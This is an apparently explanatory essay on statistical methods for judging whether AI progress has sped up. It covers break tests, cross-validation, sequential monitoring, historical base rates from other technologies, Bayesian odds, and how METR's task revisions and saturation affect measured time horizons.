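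A break in the trend can also make errors look persistent. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, considered a series with temporary scatter around a trend that changes once. If an analyst fits a single straight line to it, the residuals stay on one side of the line for long stretches, as they would if shocks accumulated. Perron showed that the standard tests, which assume at the outset that shocks have permanent effects, cannot reject that assumption here even with unlimited data. He could reject it for 11 of 14 long economic series after allowing for a drop in level in 1929, and for postwar US GNP after allowing for a change in slope in 1973.

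Critics, including Zivot and Andrews in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had treated the dates of his breaks as known when he had chosen them after the fact. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* examines the postwar output of seven countries without fixing the break dates, and reports that full persistence could not be rejected for five of them, including the United States.

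Lasting shocks can also be mistaken for a break. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995) found in *Spurious Break* that when shocks persist fully and there is no break, the best-fitting breakpoint tends to fall near the middle of the series. Bai (1998) later proved this in *A Note on Spurious Break*. Accumulated shocks make a series wander, and two lines can fit a wandering path much better than one. A break in the middle of a chart therefore deserves extra suspicion if shocks might be lasting.

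Some tests are meant to work for both temporary and fully persistent shocks. *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* describes one whose false-alarm rate is nearly the same in both cases. The test estimates persistence from the data and, as Casini and Perron explain, rounds the estimate up to 1, or full persistence, when it is close enough. The margin is one divided by the square root of the number of points, which is 0.28 for 13 records, so any estimate above 0.72 counts as full persistence. This is sensible, but the false-alarm rate is only guaranteed for long series, and an estimate from 13 points could easily fall on the wrong side of the cutoff.

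### Scoring one line against two

Instead of testing for a break, an analyst can fit several models and choose the one with the best score. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores a model by how closely it fits, with a penalty for each coefficient. For normal errors, leaving out a constant, it is

BIC = n ln(S / n) + p ln(n)

where S is the sum of squared residuals and p is the number of coefficients. Lower is better. For the invented series, a single line scores 12 ln(15.75/12) + 2 ln(12) = 8.2. Two lines, split after the eighth reading, score 2.0, or 4.5 if the breakpoint counts as a fifth coefficient. The two lines win either way, although the Chow test with a correction for searching left the matter open.

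The BIC penalizes extra parameters too lightly to serve as a test for a break in a short series. When a 12-point series has no break, two lines split at a date chosen in advance have a lower BIC than one line 19% of the time. With 20 points, this happens 9% of the time. These rates assume independent errors and a penalty that doesn't count the break date as a parameter. Searching for the best date raises them, and so do persistent shocks. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, found that when shocks persist and a series has no breaks, choosing the number of breaks by BIC gives too many. A small difference in BIC between one line and two is therefore no reason to announce a new trend.

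Analysts can also test which model predicts better. In *expanding-window cross-validation*, they fit each model to the early part of the series, predict the later points and record the errors. They then add one point to the early part and repeat until the data run out. Epoch AI compared eight curve shapes this way, starting with at least four or five points for each curve. It decided beforehand to judge them mainly by their typical prediction error over the following six months.

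This guards against a flexible curve that fits the past closely but predicts badly. It also addresses a forecaster's question more directly than a significance test does. But the predictions overlap, so there are fewer independent trials than predictions. The fifth of the 13 ECI records dates from June 2025 and the last from June 2026, which leaves room for only two separate six-month periods.

A recent break is especially hard to evaluate because a model can't use it until there are readings after it. Suppose an analyst has the first ten invented readings and suspects a break after the eighth. A single line predicts the last two readings with errors of 2.1 and 3.3 points. A new line for readings nine and ten misses each by 1 point. The new line does better, but only on two predictions from the same short burst.

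Epoch AI repeated the comparison with observations left out, and kept any curve that beat the best overall curve in at least 5% of the trials. With 10 to 20 data points, cross-validation can rule out curves that forecast badly, but several quite different ones will often remain.

### Testing after every release

People who follow AI progress check for a change in trend whenever a new model comes out, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If independent errors have a true mean of zero and their average is tested at the 5% level after each new observation, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. At seven records a year, twenty tests take about three years.

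*Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, Stinchcombe and White, 1996) explains that a test designed for a fixed set of data can't be reapplied as new data arrive, because anyone who keeps applying it will, with probability one, eventually find a break that doesn't exist. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that a running total of random errors, measured in its own standard deviations, will sooner or later cross any fixed limit.

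They solve this by raising the limit as monitoring goes on, so that the chance of ever crossing it by accident stays near 5%. One of their two procedures is based on a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart. In the usual version, the analyst forecasts each new score from the earlier ones, divides the miss by its standard error and adds the result to a running total. Positive and negative misses tend to cancel while the trend holds, but if progress speeds up, the misses are mostly positive and the total climbs.

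CUSUM charts can miss a change in slope because, as Zivot notes, they mainly detect changes in level. If the analyst extends the line through the first eight invented readings, the next four differ from it by −1.9, −0.9, +1.2 and +2.2 points. Although the slope has risen by 70%, the running total of these differences ends at only +0.6, because the dip just after the break offsets most of the later gains.

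Detection also takes time, and Chu and colleagues found that the delay depends on the size of the change. A break long after monitoring began is a particular problem because the old data dilute the new. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) developed a version that uses estimates from a moving window of recent data, and it compared favorably in their simulations when the change came late.

An observer who plans a fixed number of tests can use a cruder method and divide the 5% false-alarm rate equally among them. With ten tests, each is allowed 0.5%, and the threshold rises from about 2 standard errors to 2.8. This makes real changes somewhat harder to detect, but the method is easy to state in advance and easy for others to check.

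### A simulation test for short series

Christiano's method also works for a dozen AI releases, for which there are no published thresholds. The analyst simulates many histories in which the pace never changes, then counts how often a search finds a speed-up at least as large as the one in the actual data.

1. Write down the search rules: which dates are allowed, how few points a segment may have and whether the two lines must meet at the breakpoint.
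2. Apply them to the real series. Record the breakpoint with the largest F and the slope ratio there.
3. Fit one line to the whole real series and record its slope and residual standard deviation.
4. Create an artificial series with the same release dates. Each score is the value of that line on the date plus a random error with the recorded spread.
5. Search the artificial series by exactly the same rules, and record the largest F and the slope ratio at that breakpoint.
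6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 about 10,000 times.
7. Calculate the share of artificial series with a slope ratio at least as high as the real one. This is the p-value, the chance of seeing so large an apparent speed-up if the pace was steady. Do the same for F.

People are most tempted to skip step 5. If they test each artificial series only at the breakpoint found in the real data, they leave out the effect of searching for a breakpoint, and the p-value is far too small.

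The minimum segment length also has a large effect on the slope ratio. In the invented series, the residual spread around the single line is 1.25 points. With that spread and four readings after a fixed break, chance alone typically moves the slope ratio about 0.3 away from 1. With three readings, it typically moves the ratio by more than 0.4, so a ratio of 1.9 would be only about two standard errors from no change. A search that allows short final segments will therefore often find ratios far from 1 by chance. This is a good reason to report F as well, since it accounts for the length of each segment.

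If the real series contains only record-setting models, the analyst should simulate all releases and keep only the records, so that the artificial histories resemble the real one. The test is also worth repeating with persistent shocks, where each simulated score is the previous one plus an average step and a random change. A speed-up that stands out in both versions is much more convincing than one that stands out only when errors are assumed to be independent. If the two versions disagree, the analyst should report a range of p-values.

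Simulation can also show what a method would miss. The analyst adds a known speed-up to the artificial series and counts how often, and how soon, the search detects it. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores for a world where the growth of AI capabilities suddenly doubles in 2027. Their method fits a line with one bend, mainly to the leading models, and it identified the change about three months after it happened. They also ran the method on data with no acceleration to measure false positives.

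A smaller change would take longer to detect. A 50% speed-up would take about five months with independent errors and about a year with fully persistent shocks, assuming the wait grows in line with the standard error of the slope.

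## How often do technology trends jump, bend or stall?

A borderline test result for a change in trend is more credible in a field where trends change often. AI indexes are too new to show how often their trends change, but some other technologies have records going back decades.

### Forecasting 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer. Their data, from a Santa Fe Institute database, included 10 to 39 years of annual figures for each technology's production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. They used every technology with suitable data, whether or not its progress was remarkable.

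Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's law uses annual production instead of cumulative production. The other three rules were Wright's law with a one-year lag, Wright's law combined with Moore's, and Wright's law combined with Goddard's.

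Nagy and colleagues compared the rules by expanding-window cross-validation, making forecasts from every possible past date. They dropped the rule combining Wright's and Moore's laws because it fitted past data well but forecast badly. Of the remaining rules, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

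The two leading rules performed similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of production and production doubles every two years, cost falls about 11% a year, so both rules give the same forecast.

The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 for each extra year of forecasting. A forecast for home solar electricity, based on data to 2009, put the cost at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and at 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Even for a technology with a long and fairly steady trend, the expected error is a factor of 2 after eleven years and about 5 after twenty-one.

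### A random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues measured errors around a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that shocks last. If y is the logarithm of cost, their model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the drift and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest value and add τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. The variance of the forecast error is then

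K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the drift is known exactly. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast multiplies by τ. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and the second is larger beyond that point. In practice K is also unknown, and when the forecast error is measured in units of K estimated from the same m changes, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5 and 1.15 for m = 16.

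For solar modules, K is 0.15 and the cost has fallen by about 10% a year. With five years of data, the bracketed term for a ten-year forecast is 10 + 100/5 = 30. The typical forecast error (one standard deviation) is then 0.15 × √30 = 0.82 on the log scale, or a factor of 2.3 in cost. With 33 years of data, the bracketed term falls to 13 and the typical error falls to a factor of 1.7.

In the real series, a good year tends to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying a share θ of each year's shock into the next year's change. The bracket then becomes

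[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0, this is the original expression. With θ = 0.63, the value that best matched the real errors, the 30 in the solar example becomes 51 and the 13 becomes 24. The table gives the typical error for solar modules as a factor, treating K as known.

| Years ahead | 5 years of data, independent shocks | 5 years, correlated shocks | 33 years, independent shocks | 33 years, correlated shocks |
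|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, after removing 13 that showed no significant improvement. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the last five yearly changes. The model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones when it assumed independent shocks, but matched them with correlated shocks (θ = 0.63). They had chosen that value to fit the errors, so the agreement in overall size proves little. However, the same value also reproduced the growth of the errors over 20 horizons and the shape of their distribution. Averaging the estimates from individual series gave a θ of only 0.25, which the shape of the distribution ruled out. Like the 13 ECI records, most of these series were too short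 to show how long shocks last.

The forecasts also improved as m rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as expected if each technology improved at a constant rate. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in their data, but these were too small or too rare to make the older data misleading.

Their estimates also show how much a measured rate can vary when the underlying trend hasn't changed. If shocks are independent, the average rates in two successive five-year periods typically differ by K × √(2/5). For solar modules this is 0.095, almost as large as the drift, so costs could easily fall by 5% a year in one period and 15% a year in the next. For computer memory, with a drift of 0.45 and a K of 0.38, the typical difference is about half the drift. Technologies that improved faster were generally more volatile, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the drift.

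### Jumps measured in years of progress

A few events fall far outside the ordinary fluctuation that a random walk describes. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, looked for such events in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). The group collected suggestions of sudden advances and then searched for data on related measures. The 38 trends it examined included bridge spans, ship sizes and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

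AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a measure rises by 2 units a year and was last recorded at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the advance came 95 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

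Twenty of the trends had 88 jumps between them, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. The average trend had one such jump per thousand years. Computer chess had no jump of even 10 years' progress between 1984 and 2018, and image recognition had none when the neural network AlexNet won a major contest in 2012.

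*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that jumps in level and changes in slope often occur together, which is the most useful finding for telling them apart. At a glance, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Those 14 were among the 20 trends that had any jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking, but suggested that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely.

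Part of the link may come from the way AI Impacts measured jumps. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until the late 1980s and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. One year of progress at the new rate equals almost 14 years at the old one, so a change of slope alone would register as a jump at the next reading.

After other jumps, progress stalled. The steamship *Great Eastern*, built in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It failed commercially, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The size of its jump depends on the assumed trend. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential curve, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve that fitted earlier warships better. The record height of Egypt's pyramids rose from 62.5 to 146.5 meters in about a century, and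 then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

These counts cannot serve directly as base rates, because people suggested the cases for how dramatic they were. AI Impacts (2019) had no formal procedure for selecting cases and warned that its cases were probably heavily skewed toward large jumps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound.

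*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum post, avoids some of this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Its author judged that 19 had a discontinuity, including 12 with a big one, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. If a third of those 12 passed AI Impacts' stricter test, 8% of the 50 technologies would have had a large, robust jump, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. These are one person's judgments, mostly based on an encyclopedia entry for each technology.

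Both counts also cover much larger changes than those in question for AI, so a base rate for AI has to come from smaller changes. At 14.2 points a year, ten years of progress on the ECI is 142 points, about three times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. AI Impacts wouldn't have counted any AI release on that index as a jump. Even if the pace doubled, the index would take years to get ten years ahead of its old trend.

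### Bends and stalls in computing and elsewhere

Supercomputers are a well-dated example of a slowdown. The TOP500 list ranks the world's 500 fastest machines twice a year by their speed on a standard calculation. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) reports that the performance of the last machine on the list grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008 and 1.55 a year afterward. The doubling time rose from 13 months to 19, so the slope on a logarithmic scale fell to 0.68 times its earlier value.

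TOP500's editors took six years to be sure that growth had slowed. In June 2014, TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) said only that the last machine on the list "appears" to be on a different trajectory. In November, TOP500 changed this to "now clearly". The slowdown didn't show in the average performance of all 500 machines until 2013, because a few enormous new systems kept the average on its old trend. Anyone following the average would have dated the change five years later than someone following the last machine.

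Strohmaier and colleagues also found the main cause of the slowdown. Performance per processor grew by 45% a year throughout, but growth in the number of processors in a typical new machine fell from 29% a year before 2008 to 7% after. Combining the two gives annual growth factors of 1.87 before 2008 and 1.55 after, close to what the list showed.

The number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip rose in bursts, despite its reputation for steady growth. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found six waves of growth in Intel's processors between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely grew for at least three. A tenfold rise over six years averages 47% a year, or 29% if three flat years are included. Someone looking at only three years of data could have reported a boom or a stall, depending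 on the dates, and could not have known that a stall was temporary until the next wave began.

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) studied more than 4,400 rocket launches. The cost of sending a kilogram into orbit fell quickly until the early 1970s, stayed roughly flat until the early 1990s and then fell again. A structural break test indicated that the decline sped up further in 2010, the year SpaceX introduced its Falcon 9 rocket. A cost curve fitted to data up to 2015 underestimated how far costs would fall over the next ten years, even though the data already included five years of the faster decline.

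The same test dated an acceleration in solar power to 2006, though few people would have noticed it then. Nagy and colleagues, with data to 2009, reported that solar costs had recently risen because materials were expensive, and that industry experts expected the rise to be brief. Some of the later speed-up was therefore probably costs returning to their old trend from an unusually high starting point, much as a weak GPT-5 Pro record made the next ECI window look faster.

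The supercomputer list had one lasting change of pace in about 21 years, launch costs had three in 65 and solar power had one in 48. Combined, that is five changes in 134 years, or about 4% a year. Three of the five were speed-ups, a rate of about 2% a year. These rates are rough because some series drew attention only after they had changed, which pushes the count up, and annual data hide small changes, which pushes it down. Counting each wave of transistor density as a speed-up would give about 11% a year for that series, but those speed-ups didn't last.

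### Is AI a typical technology?

AI may change pace more often than rockets or solar panels, for two reasons. Companies are rapidly increasing the money and computing power they put into it, and AI systems now do some of the research that produces their successors.

Nagy and colleagues regularly found production growing exponentially, so rapidly growing inputs are less unusual than they seem. They concluded that information technology improves faster than other technologies but follows the same kind of curve. Inputs that grow by a steady percentage can produce a straight line on a logarithmic scale, however high the percentage. The line bends when the growth of inputs changes, as it did for supercomputers in 2008. Space launch may be an example of an upward bend, since the annual payload sent to orbit grew by an average of 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and by 31% a year after that.

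An observer should therefore ask whether AI's inputs have started to grow faster. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tested whether an acceleration or a sudden break fit the growth in computing power used for training better than a steady exponential. Neither fit robustly better, although the data couldn't rule out an acceleration.

Even good data on inputs would leave much unexplained. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on production usually missed in the same direction as forecasts based on time alone, and by a similar amount. Most of these errors apparently had causes other than unexpected changes in production.

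Feedback is a better reason to treat AI differently. Computing offers a partial precedent, since engineers have long used computers to design better ones. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that all the relevant measures of performance have improved faster than exponentially over a long enough span. The data couldn't show which of several accelerating curves was right, and some of those curves reach infinity at a finite date. But Farmer and Lafond suggest that a plain exponential may still be a reasonable approximation over 50 years or less. This history supports a higher prior for gradual acceleration, but is much weaker evidence for expecting a sudden break in a particular quarter.

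In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. If AI follows this pattern, a run of strong releases would be weaker evidence of a change, which could offset part of the higher prior.

Forecasters can weigh feedback directly, which a historical count can't do. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reports a survey, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. They forecast growth in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If computing power doubles and algorithms need half as much of it, effective compute grows fourfold. The participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period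 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median more than doubled to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%.

The unconditional forecasts come to about 6% and 2.5% a year if spread evenly from August 2025 to the end of 2028. They are for a threefold acceleration that lasts long enough to fill the gap, so a 50% speed-up over a similar period should be more likely. But this was a pilot with 18 people. METR warned that some participants may have understood the definitions differently, and participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

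### From a base rate to odds

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with the evidence from a particular run:

odds after the run = odds before the run × likelihood ratio

The odds of a speed-up are the chance that it has happened divided by the chance that it hasn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data if there was a speed-up divided by the probability of the same data if there wasn't.

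The prior probability that the pace rose at some point in the year before a run of releases could be as low as 2%, based on the count of lasting speed-ups above. It could be as high as 20% for someone who expects AI to speed up about once every five years, roughly twice as often as new waves of transistor density began.

The run consists of five record-setting models in six months, with a fitted slope of 20 ECI points a year. The old rate was 14.2, and the slope-error formula gives a standard error of 2.9. The observer compares no change with a 50% speed-up, to 21.3 points a year. For normal errors, the likelihood ratio is

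exp{[(20 − 14.2)² − (20 − 21.3)²] / (2 × 2.9²)} = 6.7

The low prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.020. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 6.7 gives odds of 0.14, or a 12% chance. The high prior odds of 0.25 become 1.7, or a 63% chance. If shocks persist fully, the standard error is about 6.2 and the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Averaging the probability of the data under independent errors and persistent shocks, with equal weight on each, gives a ratio of 3.1.

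| Chance of a speed-up before the run | After it, independent errors | After it, equal weight to both | After it, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 20% | 63% | 44% | 28% |

If the errors are independent, the slope is 2.0 standard errors above the old rate, so it would pass the usual significance test. An observer with the low prior should still think a speed-up unlikely. Assuming a different size of speed-up would make little difference, because no alternative can produce a likelihood ratio above 7.4 for a result of 2.0 standard errors.

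With a longer run, the conclusion depends less on the prior and more on what is assumed about the errors. If ten releases over a full year rose at 21.3 points a year, the likelihood ratio would be over a million with independent errors, making a real change almost certain under either prior. With fully persistent shocks, the ratio would be about 3, and the probability of a real change would rise to only 6% from the low prior. As with the significance tests, choosing the window after seeing the scores makes these ratios too high.

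## Can the measurement itself create an apparent speed-up?

In January 2026, METR changed the tasks behind its time horizons and retested 14 models. The models hadn't changed, but the horizons of models released since 2023 appeared to double every 131 days instead of every 165. A breakpoint test can't show that the change came from the new tasks, because the scores really do follow a steeper line, so someone has to check separately whether the tasks changed.

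### METR's January 2026 revision

METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, so the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. It also changed the definition or the human completion time of 53 others, which left 102 of the original tasks unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had a small effect on the results.

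The table shows the doubling times before and after the revision, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Start of trend | Doubling time in days, old tasks | Doubling time in days, new tasks | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 | none |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) | +26% |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | +23% |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster under the new version, but 20% is roughly how much the doubling time fell. The number of doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

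The rate since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old horizons in both fits. Among later models, the horizons of the older ones fell and those of the newer ones rose. The largest drop was for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the largest rise was for GPT-5, from 138 minutes to 214. Between these two models, released 21 months apart, the horizon doubled 4.0 times on the old tasks and 5.9 times on the new ones.

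The revision therefore made the whole series look more curved. The rate since 2024 was 1.8 times the rate since 2019 on the old tasks and 2.2 times on the new tasks.

Over the last few months of the series, the revision had the opposite effect. On the old tasks, the pace rose from 1.8 doublings a year between o3 and GPT-5 to 3.6 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the new tasks, it fell from 2.7 to 1.9. An observer at the end of 2025 could have reported that the pace had doubled or that it had slowed, depending on which tasks were used to measure the same three models.

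METR considers the new suite an improvement, and the added long tasks made recent horizons more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. The new doubling time since 2023 is also inside the old interval. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites have 155 in common, so the shift is larger than this comparison suggests. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend. The fits also use different sets of record-setting models, with 17 in the old version and 11 in the new one.

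The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* treated the revision as confirmation that progress had been faster since 2024. The revision is weak confirmation, because METR retested much the same models, mostly on the same tasks. A better test can show that an old estimate was too low, but the 23% difference between the two versions reflects a change in the test.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

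Many errors in a horizon do no harm to the trend. On a logarithmic scale,

measured log₂ h = true log₂ h + e

where e is the error in doublings. A constant e leaves the slope unchanged. If e grows by Δe over a window of L years, it adds Δe/L doublings a year to the slope.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original time-horizon study, listed several errors that are harmless to the trend because they would move old and new models together. For example, averaging human times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make them about 25% longer, and hiring top engineers would make them shorter. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in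 every variation.

Kwa argued that even an error that grows with task length would barely affect the long trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the recorded times were correct for the shortest tasks and double the true times for the longest, with the error growing evenly in between, one of the 13 doublings would be false and the measured rate would be about 8% too high.

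Measurement error can distort a short window much more. If the same error appeared only on the longest tasks, and the leading models reached those tasks within a single year, then one of that year's 2.8 measured doublings would come from the error. The true rate would be 1.8 doublings per year, so the measured rate would be 56% too high.

The measurement could plausibly create an apparent speed-up, because METR has human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimates the rest. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a systematic error in those estimates could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. Measurement error could also make the trend look too flat. If METR assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it had.

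### How the analysis affects the newest models

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR examined how much the horizons depended on the statistical model. Most of the reasonable alternatives lowered the latest models' 50% horizons and changed older models' horizons less, which makes the trend less steep.

METR had just corrected one such error. Its curve-fitting penalized steep curves (regularization), which made each model's fitted success rate fall too gradually as tasks got longer. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its flattened curve crossed 50% at too long a task length, overstating its horizon. The same flattening understated the horizons of weak models, which fail most of the tasks. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. An error that built up to this size over three years would have raised the measured rate by about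 4%, compared with about 13% if it had built up over one year.

The shape of the success curve has a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes, where METR's curve predicts almost certain success. A failure where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as heavily against the fit as one where it predicts 50%. Such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and METR had no tasks over 30 hours to constrain its far end. When Barry changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results.

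Barry also tried curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and several that assume no particular formula. Some of them lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model's curve the same steepness.

The choice of tasks can also affect the measured pace. About 15% of the suite is public, so a company could have trained on it. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorized them. The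 high scores seem legitimate, since the model is strong at optimization problems in general.

Even so, those few tasks determine how fast progress appears to be. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and came out two and a half months before Opus 4.6. Going from 5 hours to 12 in that time implies a doubling time of two months, while going to only 7 hours 11 minutes implies nearly five months.

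Barry was least certain about noise in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. About 80% of METR's estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. If the errors are symmetrical, about one in ten four-hour tasks is recorded as taking sixteen hours or more, and a model that solves it gets credit for a much longer task. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore more likely to be overestimates. To gauge the effect, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose and extrapolated back to zero noise.

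| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6 or other recent models | Effect on older models |
|---|---|---|
| Remove regularization | up to 20% lower | smaller |
| Use another success curve | up to 35% lower | generally smaller |
| Leave out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | mostly within 5% to 10% |
| Correct for noise in human times | about 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | little before Opus 4.5 |
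| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | smaller |

The percentages overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. With the noise correction and private tasks only, METR's usual curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half the published figure but still just inside the published interval. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices.

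### Saturated tests

Opus 4.6's result was so sensitive to these choices because the model had nearly saturated the suite. On most tests, saturation looks like a slowdown. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a very capable model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

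A time horizon has no such ceiling. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve has to be extended past them to find where it crosses 50%, and the resulting estimate can be far too high or too low. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. The difference between 8 and 20 hours is nearly six months of progress.

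The data were sparse even before saturation. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, points out that the leading models had horizons of one to four hours that year, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose measured horizon was 59 minutes, solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its next model on such contests could have raised the measured horizon considerably with little progress in anything else.

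Another post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that the intervals are too wide to show a trend over anything less than several years. It gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart and clearly differed in ability. The post slightly overstates the problem, because models share much of their error, which makes comparisons between them more precise than the separate intervals suggest. But its criticism is fair for the newest point on the chart.

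METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated. In May, a notice on METR's chart said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are expensive because METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Adding longer tasks lets the suite measure longer horizons, but it also changes the test again. A pace calculated from horizons measured before and after such a change means little unless METR also tests the earlier models on the new tasks.

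### Which models end up on the chart

Plotting only record-setting models favors scores that are too high by chance. Suppose several companies release equally capable models, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about the standard error of a recent leading model's ECI score. The best of three scores will be 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of ten 2.8 points too high.

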